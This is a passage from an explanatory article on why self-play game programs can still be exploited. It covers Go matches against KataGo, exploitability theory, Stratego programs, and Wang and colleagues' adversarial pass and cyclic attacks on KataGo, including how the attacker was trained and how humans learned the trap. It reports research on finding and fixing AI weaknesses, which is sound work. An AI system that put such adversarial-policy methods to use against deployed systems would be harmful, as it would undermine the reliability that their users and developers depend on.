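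People also disagree about why a quiet style should help. The usual explanation is that programs fight better because they calculate further ahead. Morse thought that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was better at judging which of several positions was best. On this view, fights are dangerous to humans because they create so many possible outcomes to compare. Both explanations are reasons for a human to keep the position simple, but they differ on how more search might affect the game. If Shin's advantage was in calculation, giving KataGo more time might have removed it.

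The time limit may also have mattered. Morse reported that people who ran KataGo at home with far more search sometimes got different moves, including during the fight in game 2. A different move there might still have lost, because KataGo was behind throughout that fight. Finding out whether the limit affected the result would require playing out the game from those positions many times, with both 20 seconds and several minutes per move.

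Three games are also too few for a reliable estimate of Shin's chances. Two wins in three are consistent with a winning chance anywhere from about 9% to 99% (95% confidence interval). The match does give some evidence that he did better than professionals do against FineArt, since a player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two out of three only about 3% of the time. But Shin is stronger than most professionals and had much more time to think, so his result could be explained without a flaw in KataGo.

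The order of the results adds little evidence that Shin's chances improved after the first game. If his chances had been the same in all three games, a record of two wins and one loss would still have started with the loss one time in three. A tester would need roughly 90 games in each style to detect a change of style that raised his winning chance from 50% to 70%.

More games under the same rules would not show why Shin won, because the conditions that might explain his wins were present in every game. Shin always had the two-stone handicap, and KataGo always had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. The organisers would need to vary these conditions one at a time. They could keep the two stones but give KataGo several minutes per move, or ask other professionals to use Shin's opening. The changes possible for next year would help only partly, because if the organisers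 both turned on the handicap mode and let KataGo compute during Shin's turns, a KataGo win would not show which change was responsible.

Shin most likely won because of the handicap and a well-chosen style, perhaps helped by the limit on KataGo's search. There is little sign of a weakness in the strict sense. Morse said that the known attack on KataGo played no part in the match, and KataGo did not suddenly lose a game it had been winning. The method also seems to require a player of Shin's ability.

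### Crouching and deliberately bad play

A video game gives a much clearer example of a weakness. In 2017, Vlad Firoiu, William Whitney and Joshua Tenenbaum described an agent that played Super Smash Bros. Melee, a game in which characters try to knock each other off a stage. The agent had trained by self-play and beat professional players. Then one player found that when he crouched at the edge of the stage, the agent stopped attacking and eventually fell off the other side.

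Crouching requires almost no skill, so a beginner could have used the same trick, whereas Shin had to play accurately for almost five hours to win game 2. The trick did not depend on a handicap, and it did much more than narrow the agent's advantage. More search was not an option, because the agent chose its actions directly from its network without looking ahead. The report describes a simple action followed by a complete breakdown, although this was an observation and not an experiment with counted trials.

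Ke Jie made a similar claim about Go in August 2026. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Sanyan Caijing, reports that he told livestream viewers a human could beat the best programs by playing "like an idiot". He said the method relied on a bug, not on real strength. People had first used weak programs to beat strong ones, then found that humans could do it too. The player makes messy, bad-looking moves and the program follows along until its position collapses. According to Ke, this can work even if the human gives the program nine handicap stones.

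Shin needed to receive two stones, whereas Ke claimed that a method could win after giving away nine. No ordinary difference in style could make up for such a large disadvantage, so if the method works reliably, the program must be badly misjudging some position that the human can create.

Bad moves alone would not be enough, since beginners make them all the time and lose. Ke's account resembles the known attack on KataGo, in which bad-looking moves prepare a trap. In one game described by FAR AI, the attacker played poorly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its own winning chances at over 90%. The attacker then set a trap that a human would easily have seen. The method therefore works partly because the program fails to recognise the purpose of some moves.

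The report of Ke's remarks does not give a program version, a game record or a success rate. In it, Ke said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known the trick. This is hard to check because DeepMind never released the program he played. Research on KataGo makes it plausible that AlphaGo had a similar weakness, but exploiting it might have required a different trap.

Morse gave almost the opposite account of current KataGo, telling Lantz that the known method no longer works because the developers retrained the program. He also believed that KataGo still misjudges many other kinds of position, most of them harder for humans to understand. Morse and Ke may have been talking about different programs or versions. An ordinary amateur could test Ke's claim by playing the method repeatedly against a specific version of KataGo, first in even games and then while giving it nine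 stones.

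## What self-play guarantees about exploitability

Exploitability measures how much the best possible opponent could win against an agent. An amateur who tests Ke Jie's method can find out only whether that one method works. Zero exploitability is a much stricter standard than beating the world champion. An agent that met it would never need to adapt to a human opponent, because nobody could beat it on average.

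### Calculating exploitability

For a two-player zero-sum game, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

expl(π) = ½ × [max J(a, π₂) − min J(π₁, b)]

- J(x, y) is player 1's average score when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y.
- π₁ and π₂ are the agent's strategies as player 1 and as player 2.
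- The maximum is over every strategy a that an opponent could use as player 1, and the minimum is over every strategy b that an opponent could use as player 2.

The first term is what a best-responding opponent wins as player 1. The second is the agent's score as player 1 against the same kind of opponent, so subtracting it adds the opponent's winnings as player 2. Half the total is the opponent's average winnings per game if it plays each role half the time. Any advantage of moving first cancels out, so the calculation doesn't require the value of the game.

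Suppose one rock-paper-scissors program plays rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%, while another always plays paper. These are the average scores per round for each reply:

| Reply | Against the mixed program | Against the paper program |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.2 | −1 |
| Paper | +0.2 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | +1 |

The mixed program has an exploitability of 0.2, because paper earns 0.2 a round against it on average and no reply earns more. The paper program has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible. Yet if the two programs play each other, the paper program wins by an average of 0.2 a round.

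Exploitability is a crude measure in chess and Go, where a program may always give the same reply to the same moves. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program that loses to one line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the winning line.

### The argument that self-play is robust

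The usual argument for expecting self-play to produce an agent without weaknesses has four premises:

1. Self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium.
2. In a two-player zero-sum game, no opponent can exploit an equilibrium strategy.
3. The trained network represents that strategy.
4. Training covers the positions that an opponent can force.

If all four were true, a human could study the agent for years and still do no better than break even. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) made a claim of this kind in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that the training of DeepNash, a DeepMind program for the board game Stratego, converged in practice to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

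Of the four premises, only the one about equilibrium strategies is a theorem. Whether the other three hold depends on the game, the training method and the network.

### Convergence and cycling

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program always learns the best response to its latest version. If the first version plays rock, the second plays paper, the third plays scissors, and the fourth plays rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so the developers see steady progress, but each has an exploitability of 1.

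Fictitious play, a method from 1951, avoids this by playing the best response to the average of all earlier versions. The program again starts with rock and answers with paper. The average is now half rock and half paper, so the best response is still paper. If the program breaks ties by choosing a move it did not just play, the first ten versions average 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, with an exploitability of 0.1. After 100 versions, the exploitability is 0.01.

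The newest version still plays a single move every time, so its own exploitability is always 1. To benefit from fictitious play, developers must keep the old versions and pick one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. AlphaZero did neither, since it always used its latest weights. KataGo's data window includes games by older versions, but each of those versions played against itself, so the games don't show whether the newest version still beats the older ones.

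Self-play works well when strength is transitive, meaning that an agent that beats the latest version also beats the earlier ones. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) proves that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game between agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. In the cyclic part, wins against some agents balance losses against others.

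Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, a game in which strategies often beat one another in cycles. Each player divides ten coins among three areas, the player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of 5-3-2 loses to 2-5-3, which loses to 3-2-5, which loses to 5-3-2. The final self-play agent did worse than the groups of agents produced by three other methods. When the researchers kept all the self-play agents instead of only the last, the group slightly outperformed two of the three. In their other test game, keeping all the agents narrowed the gap, but self-play still came last. So at least in Blotto, much of self-play's weakness came from discarding the old agents.

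Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that Go also contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their construction, each player begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identification number. Once both numbers are known, the players win or lose on purpose according to a table, which can be designed to contain any cycle. These strategies are weak, and nobody would play Go this way.

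Czarnecki and colleagues argue that cycles are common among mediocre players but rarer among stronger ones, a pattern they compare to the shape of a spinning top. They sampled about 1,000 agents per game for several small games, including Go on a 3×3 board, and simulated training with groups of different sizes. Small groups kept cycling, but above a critical size, which depended on the game, training reached the strongest agent in almost every case.

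If Czarnecki and colleagues are right, strong agents need to train against fewer kinds of opponent, which would help explain why plain self-play succeeded in Go. But the attack on KataGo creates a cycle that includes a superhuman program. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Czarnecki and colleagues generated their agents by varying the depth and random seed of ordinary search programs, which is unlikely to produce such a specialised opponent.

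### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, combined several of these methods into one, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of policies, such as one that moves at random.
2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a table.
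3. Use the table to decide how often an opponent should use each policy.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those frequencies, add it to the set, and return to step 2.

The rule in step 3 determines the method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives self-play, and equal weights give fictitious play. Using a Nash equilibrium of the table as the weights gives an older algorithm, double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starts with rock and adds paper. Paper is the equilibrium of those two, so the algorithm adds scissors next. The equilibrium of all three is the even mixture, and the algorithm stops there.

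A real game needs many more policies, and each one requires a complete training run. Lanctot and colleagues also found that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents learns nothing about parts of the game those opponents never reach, so they gave every policy in the set a minimum chance of being the opponent. The league that trained the StarCraft II program AlphaStar is related to these methods.

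### Recent results on convergence

Newer methods try to stop the cycling without storing old policies. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy π to maximise

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the average value of the policy's moves. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term penalises moving away from a fixed reference policy ρ, often one that chooses at random. The third penalises moving too far from the current policy πₜ in one step. The numbers α and η set the strength of these penalties. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that faces too much rock still shifts towards paper, but the second penalty pulls it back towards even probabilities, so each swing is smaller than the last. Because this penalty can also distort the final strategy, developers usually weaken it as training proceeds.

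General-purpose learning methods with suitable penalties of this kind did at least as well as PSRO and the algorithm behind DeepNash in tests by Rudolph and colleagues. They made 7,000 training runs and wrote software to calculate exact exploitability in five games with millions of distinct decision situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players cannot see each other's marks. A 2026 paper, *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VRPO, which reached at least 15% lower exploitability than the general-purpose methods while using about 5% more computation.

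Self-play can get closer to equilibrium than many researchers expected. But the evidence comes from games small enough for a computer to check every possible line of play. For larger games, the VRPO paper uses matches between agents as its standard measure.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, the agent loses exactly what the opponent gains. An equilibrium strategy therefore averages at least the value of the game against every possible opponent, including one who knows the strategy in full. If some reply could push the average below that value, the opponent would gain by switching to it, and the strategies would not have been in equilibrium.

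The guarantee covers only average results, so an equilibrium player can lose individual games of poker or Stratego. It also does not ensure large wins against weak opponents. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium strategy for Leduc poker, a toy version of the game, against a badly trained agent. The strategy won only 30% of what a best response would have won.

With three or more players, the guarantee fails. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays 1 to each of them. Everyone choosing heads is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody pays and a player who switched alone would lose 2. But if two players switch to tails, the one who stays with heads loses 2 every round.

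Choosing at random is also an equilibrium strategy, but it loses an average of 1 a round against two opponents who always make the same choice. If those opponents secretly toss a coin before each round to decide what they will both play, no strategy can lose less on average. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two players who change together may still gain from the third player's losses.

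A game with several players can also have more than one equilibrium, and a strategy from one may work poorly against strategies from another. Here, everyone choosing tails is also an equilibrium, so a player who had learned to play heads would do badly among players who had learned tails. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is safe against any strategy of the other. Go, chess, Stratego and two-player poker are all games of this kind, so the argument has different weak points when applied to them.

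### What the network represents

Even if the training method would converge with unlimited memory, its result has to fit into a network with far fewer weights than Go has positions. The network cannot store a separate answer for each position, so it has to treat similar ones alike, even though some of them need different moves.

Some networks cannot express the equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues note that certain algorithms learn a value for each move and always choose the move with the highest value. In rock-paper-scissors, such a program always plays the same move, so its exploitability is 1 however long it trains. A network with a policy output can express any set of probabilities for a single decision, but it may not learn the right ones. Timbers and colleagues trained agents with a standard reinforcement learning method for 100,000 games of Leduc poker and of the dice game Liar's Dice.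 In both games, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than one that moved at random.

A network with a small average error can still be exploitable. Suppose it chooses well in 99.99% of the positions that arise in self-play. If an opponent can always force one of the remaining positions, and the network's mistake there loses the game, the opponent can win every time unless search corrects the mistake.

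### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

Suppose a line of play requires seven unusual moves by one side, and the agent makes each of them one time in ten during self-play. If the other side's replies are the ones the agent would normally choose, the line occurs about once in ten million games (0.1⁷). A human who knows the line can choose all seven moves, so it may occur in every game of a match.

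The number of examples in training depends on how many games the agent plays:

| Program | Self-play games | Expected games that reach the line |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (three-day run) | 4.9 million | 0.5 |
| KataGo (since November 2020) | 106 million | 11 |
| Ataraxos (a newer Stratego program) | 163 million | 16 |
| DeepNash | 5.5 billion | 550 |

The line would have had a 61% chance of never appearing in AlphaGo Zero's self-play games. It would have appeared about 11 times in KataGo's games, spread over six years. The data window in Wu's original run held at most 22 million samples, or roughly 386,000 games, so at any given moment there would have been a 96% chance that it contained no example.

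The few examples would also have very little influence on training. If the network gives a value of 0.9 to a position that leads to defeat, the squared error is 3.61. If such positions make up one in ten million of the training positions, they add only 0.00000036 to the average loss. Reducing the squared error by a millionth on every other position would lower the loss more than fixing the network's mistake on this line.

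A best response to an agent could include moves that are bad against a perfect player and that two copies of a strong agent have little reason to try. An equilibrium strategy has to hold up against every move the opponent might make, including these.

Developers can change where training games start, as Wu did when he forced strange openings on KataGo. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) tested this idea in games where the important positions are hard to reach. Changing the starts let agents reach low exploitability in games where exploration is much harder, using the same amount of computation.

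The same paper shows that changing where training games start can bias the equilibrium an agent learns when players have hidden information, and it offers a way to reduce the bias. In poker, for example, suppose training games start just after a large bet, with cards dealt at random. The bettor will hold weak cards more often than a real player who chose to make that bet, so the agent may learn to call too often. Go doesn't have this problem because both players can see the whole position, but someone still has to choose starting positions that expose the agent's weaknesses.

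### Estimating exploitability in large games

Calculating exploitability exactly requires working through the whole game, which is impossible for Go or Stratego. Timbers and colleagues instead trained an attacker to approximate a best response to the agent. They fixed the agent's policy, which made the agent part of the attacker's environment. The attacker had access to that policy and used reinforcement learning and search to learn to win as much as possible.

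The attacker's average winnings over both roles are a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker wins an average of 0.3 a game, the best response wins at least 0.3 and perhaps much more. If the attacker wins nothing, the agent may have no weakness, or the attacker may have failed to find one.

Tests where the true exploitability is known show that the bound can be close or loose. Against a poker player that acts at random, Timbers and colleagues' attacker found 99% of the true exploitability, while an older method with hand-written poker knowledge found 65%. Against a player that always calls, the new attacker found 69% and the older method found 99%.

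Timbers and colleagues also trained their own versions of AlphaZero for chess and Go. In Go, the attacker learned to beat the agent however much search the agent used, although it took longer to find the exploit when the agent searched more. The attacker won by filling most of the board until the agent passed at the wrong moment, in a position that two humans would have scored as a win for the agent. The agent's network predicted a win with very high confidence. The researchers' best guess was that the network had seen such boards only early in self-play training and had since forgotten that passing would lose.

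In chess, the attacker beat a version of the agent from early in training but found no weakness in later versions. Those versions were still not close to perfect. Without search, the final network could not beat even the lowest level of Stockfish, and the full agent could not beat Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues suggest that the attacker never won a game by chance at the start, so it had no successes to learn from.

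### DeepNash and Ataraxos

Stratego makes these problems especially hard. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other player's flag. Players learn what an opposing piece is only when it battles one of their own, and the higher-ranking piece usually wins. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, so players need to bluff and guess.

DeepNash learned the setup and the moves by self-play, without search or an opponent model. Its algorithm penalizes straying from a reference policy, trains until play stabilizes, makes the result the new reference, and repeats. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash ranked third among players on the site Gravon.

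Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, give reasons to discount that result. DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on Gravon, but most top players had left the site by then. Its opponents also didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and try it again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it won. Although Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, these details weaken the case that DeepNash was near equilibrium. That claim also means little without a figure for the error, because every strategy is an approximate equilibrium if the permitted error is large enough.

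Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, also learned from scratch by self-play. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. They began training with strong penalties and large updates, then gradually reduced both. When they weakened the penalties too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit. They estimate that training cost less than $8,000, compared with at least $3 million for DeepNash.

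Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos searches before each move. A separate belief network, trained on Ataraxos's own games, generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program then tries each candidate move in many of these imagined positions, plays on for up to 40 moves using its own network to choose both sides' moves, and averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches. Finally, it shifts its move probabilities towards the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to those probabilities.

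This search treats every opponent as though they played like Ataraxos, which is risky. It normally includes a penalty for straying too far from the network's original move probabilities. In one of the team's experiments, the network alone had an Elo rating of 2,095. Adding search with the penalty raised the rating to 2,218, but search without the penalty lowered it to 1,733. Sokota and colleagues explain that, without the penalty, the search had adjusted to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

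In 2025, Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The series lasted three weeks so he could rest and prepare between games. He received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Before the series, the researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could safely reuse anything that worked. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

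### Why a match score does not measure exploitability

With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, Niemeijer averaged −0.7 a game against Ataraxos. Any opponent's average is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, though only a rough one here because of the luck in 20 games. Exploitability can't be below zero, since an opponent could copy the agent's strategy and break even, so the match does not narrow the range. The result could have been the same even if Ataraxos would lose every game to some unusual strategy that Niemeijer never tried.

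The match is still useful evidence of how hard it is for a human to find a weakness. Niemeijer was an expert with an incentive to look for one, and he did not find one in three weeks. He had more practice in Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces a side. He took 45% of the points in 50 Barrage games against a version of Ataraxos without search, counting a draw as half a point. He then took 33% in 50 games against the version with search, although both versions chose their setups in the same way. Because the second version added search, we can't tell what he had learned in the first 50 games, but he had evidently not found a reliable way to win.

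Other recent results have the same limitation. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These scores are good evidence that the agent is stronger than those players, but they don't show how it would do against an opponent who specialised in beating it.

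A program trained to attack Ataraxos could search for weaknesses much more thoroughly than Niemeijer did, because it could play millions of games. Sokota and colleagues have published their code, which would make such a test easier for other researchers. Timbers and colleagues' method would not work unchanged, because it calculates an exact probability for every possible set of hidden information, and Stratego has too many. An attacker can instead learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, which doesn't require those probabilities.

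## The cyclic attack on KataGo

Researchers had used reinforcement learning to attack self-play agents before anyone tried it on a superhuman Go program. They trained adversarial policies, which are agents that learn to beat one particular agent, called the victim, rather than to play well in general.

### Adversarial policies in simulated robotics

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots that had learned simple contests by self-play. In one contest, a two-legged runner tries to reach a finish line while a blocker tries to stop it. The robots under attack had trained for at least 680 million time steps, and each attacker trained for 20 million.

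The attacking blocker fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, yet it won 86% of its games. A blocker with ordinary training won 47% against the same runner. The researchers then hid the attacker's movements from the runner by showing it a fixed, typical starting position instead, and the runner won 99% of the time. Hiding a normal blocker in the same way made the runner do worse. The attacker therefore won because seeing its strange posture made the runner move badly, not because it physically stopped the runner.

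The attacker's posture worked because training had selected it for its effect on this runner. A blocker that moved at random won less than 1% of its games, as did one that stayed still, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to win.

These robots were not superhuman and did not use search. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

### How Wang and colleagues trained the attacker

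The attacker had to win by placing stones and passing, like any other player. It could also run KataGo's network on any position and see the outputs, but it had no access to the weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo can do at least this much. KataGo's weights stayed fixed throughout.

A stronger Go program would also beat KataGo, but Wang and colleagues did not count that as an attack. They looked for an attacker that needed much less training than KataGo and lost to players KataGo could beat.

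The attacker's training loop was similar to KataGo's, except that the attacker played against KataGo instead of against itself. It learned only from positions where it was its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The search needed a bigger change, because a normal Go program uses its own network to predict both sides' moves, and the attacker's network would have predicted KataGo's replies poorly. The attacker used the usual formula at its own turns in the search tree, but at KataGo's turns it picked a move at random according to the probabilities in KataGo's policy output. For example, the search followed a reply with a probability of 70% about seven times in ten.

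This is an exact model of KataGo without search, but KataGo often chooses better moves when it searches. The researchers also tried running a full search for each of KataGo's simulated replies, which takes far more computation. With 600 visits for the attacker and 4,096 for KataGo, one move by the attacker could require about 2.5 million evaluations. For most of the work, they modelled KataGo without search and gave the attacker 600 visits per move.

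The attacker started with random weights, so it would have lost almost every game against the full program and had few wins to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against early versions of KataGo, which the developers had kept, and moved to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. The main attacker's curriculum had 28 stages. It started with a small early network that did not search and worked up to the strongest network of the time, whose search the researchers then increased in steps from one visit to 131,072. The attacker had to win 50% of its games to advance, and 75% in the later stages.

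Training the main attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. KataGo's training had taken at least 15,881, so the attacker used no more than 14% as much computation. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much computation as KataGo, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many of them took a lot of computation because KataGo searched for so long.

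### The pass attack

The first attack that Wang and colleagues found was much simpler, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker secures one corner of the board and scatters stones across the rest. KataGo surrounds a much larger area, and human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead. KataGo then passes, the attacker passes too, and the game ends.

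Under Tromp-Taylor rules, however, the area around the scattered stones doesn't count as KataGo's territory, while the attacker's corner counts in full. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games this way against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its last move that it would win by an average of 135 points, but one more pass ended the game and it lost by an average of 86.

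KataGo had trained under these rules and received them as an input, and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style passing. These facts count against some people's suggestion that it was only passing as a sensible human would. The attacker's network predicted the results of these games accurately, so a neural network can learn to judge such positions. Wang and colleagues suspected that KataGo had seen too few similar games.

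A little search usually prevented the mistake. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move, and at 32 visits the attack no longer worked. When the attacker modelled KataGo's search, its win rate rose to 88% at 8 visits but was only 8% at 16 visits.

A hard-coded rule stopped the attack, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games against the version of KataGo that used it. The rule let KataGo pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that the opponent could never take. KataGo therefore had to keep playing, which gave it time to capture the scattered stones. The program applied the rule after the search, so the rule worked even when the network still rated passing as the best move.

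The rule also created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. Passing may be the right move, but the rule could force KataGo to play and lose the group. The researchers trained another attacker, which learned to set up this situation repeatedly.

### The cyclic attack on the board

Wang and colleagues then trained an attacker against KataGo with the passing rule in place. The attacker learned to make KataGo build a large ring of stones and then to capture the ring. In the finished position, KataGo's ring surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones, and more of the attacker's stones surround the ring.

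A strong Go player on the team analysed a typical game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move and the attacker played White:

1. White opens with poor moves, and Black soon has a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White begins a small square group in one quarter of the board. A good player would normally call it dead. Elsewhere, White plays mostly near the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.
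3. At move 74, White begins to surround the Black stones that enclose the small group. Black is strong in this area and ignores many of these moves.
4. Over more than 100 moves, White gradually closes in. Black's stones now loop around the small group and connect to themselves.
5. At move 189, Black has a last chance to save the ring with a simple move but plays elsewhere. The ring can no longer escape.
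6. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

The analyst thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found a move to save the ring. KataGo typically predicted a win with more than 99% confidence for most of the game. Its prediction often changed only one move before the capture.

Games tend to end with large margins because the attacker gives up most of the board to prepare the trap. *Cyclic attack*, a page on FAR AI's project website, lists ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The attacker won eight by 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The attacker also needs space for the ring, and in tests on different board sizes it won only on boards of 12×12 or larger.

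### How much search helps

These are Wang and colleagues' results against KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With the passing rule, the attacker still won 95.7% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a superhuman setting. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. At 10 million visits, each move would take over an hour on a good home computer.

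More search made KataGo harder to beat, although 50 games are too few to distinguish between win rates of 82% and 72%. The attacker also lost some games through its own mistakes. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with a million visits, but in five of those it had reached a position where correct play would have won.

To test whether more search would correct KataGo's mistakes, the team took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the attacker and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With its original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions. It found a winning move in two with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

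The attacker learned to counter this by making the ring's capture unavoidable sooner. Early in training, the capture became unavoidable only a move or two before it happened, so a moderate search could detect the trap. In games that the fully trained attacker won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier attacker's games against a weaker search. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations that a search may have to examine.

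The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move every time. When the network rates the ring as safe, little of the search goes to the moves that would save the ring.

### Other programs with the same weakness

The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but Wang and colleagues also tested it on two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it often mispredicted its opponents' moves.

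Those win rates are low, but a player as weak as the attacker should almost never beat either program. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online article about the attack, one of the researchers calculated that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would rank among the world's best 250.

The low win rates also don't mean that these programs judge rings better than KataGo. Wu set up cyclic positions in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and wrote in the same discussion that all three misjudged them badly. Programs with the same misjudgement may still prefer different moves, which can accidentally interrupt the attacker's preparations. Wu thought a bigger reason for the gap was that the attacker had trained specifically to beat KataGo.

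As the attacker got better at beating strong KataGo networks, it won less often against a very early, weaker one. The team's analyst thought the early network did not recognise the danger either, but made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

### The novice who beat the attacker

Tony Wang, the lead author and a Go novice, beat the cyclic attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the pass attacker twice, by more than 250 points each time, according to *Human games*, a page on the project website.

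KataGo would easily beat the same novice, so the results are non-transitive. This is good evidence that the attacker exploits a weakness in KataGo and has not become a strong Go player.

Four games by one person are a small sample, but the attacker also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server. Its rank settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. These games were a limited test because the attacker's search assumed its human opponents would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues thought that a better model of its opponents would make little difference, because the attacker had also done poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

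### How Kellin Pelrine learned the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur and a member of the research team, learned the attack by studying records of the attacker's games. He then used it himself without any help from a computer during play. *Human games* and Wang and colleagues report these results:

| Opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on KGS | Won 14 of 15 games |
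| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 or 9 handicap stones | Won every game |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Won |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Pelrine lost only one game to it, in which he captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also beat the bot after giving it nine handicap stones, which supports Ke Jie's later claim that a human could do this.

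His game against KataGo with 100,000 visits shows how a human can carry out the plan. By move 36 he had placed a small group for KataGo to surround. At move 95 he reached a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the ring. By move 122 he had surrounded the ring, and KataGo resigned at move 210. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) reports that Pelrine told the Financial Times the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult", and that an intermediate player could use it. There is some support for this in the forum discussion *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, where a member mentioned an amateur ranked 5 kyu who had reported a successful attempt. Other players have used cyclic attacks to beat FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Sai.

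The same plan kept working because JBXKata005 did not change between games. Pelrine gained experience with every game, but the bot made the same misjudgement in the fifteenth game as in the first. It varied its moves, but he could adapt because he had learned a general plan rather than a fixed sequence. The bot could not use the earlier games to adjust its play against him, even after he had captured several of its rings.

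Wang and colleagues note that people who play bots on Go servers have always had this advantage. The original attacker's results worsened only after Wu added cyclic positions to KataGo's training.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

As with the robots, unusual play alone is not enough to explain KataGo's losses. Wang and colleagues tested simple hand-written attackers, including one that placed stones at random near the edge of the board. That attacker won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but none of these attackers did well once KataGo used four visits per move.

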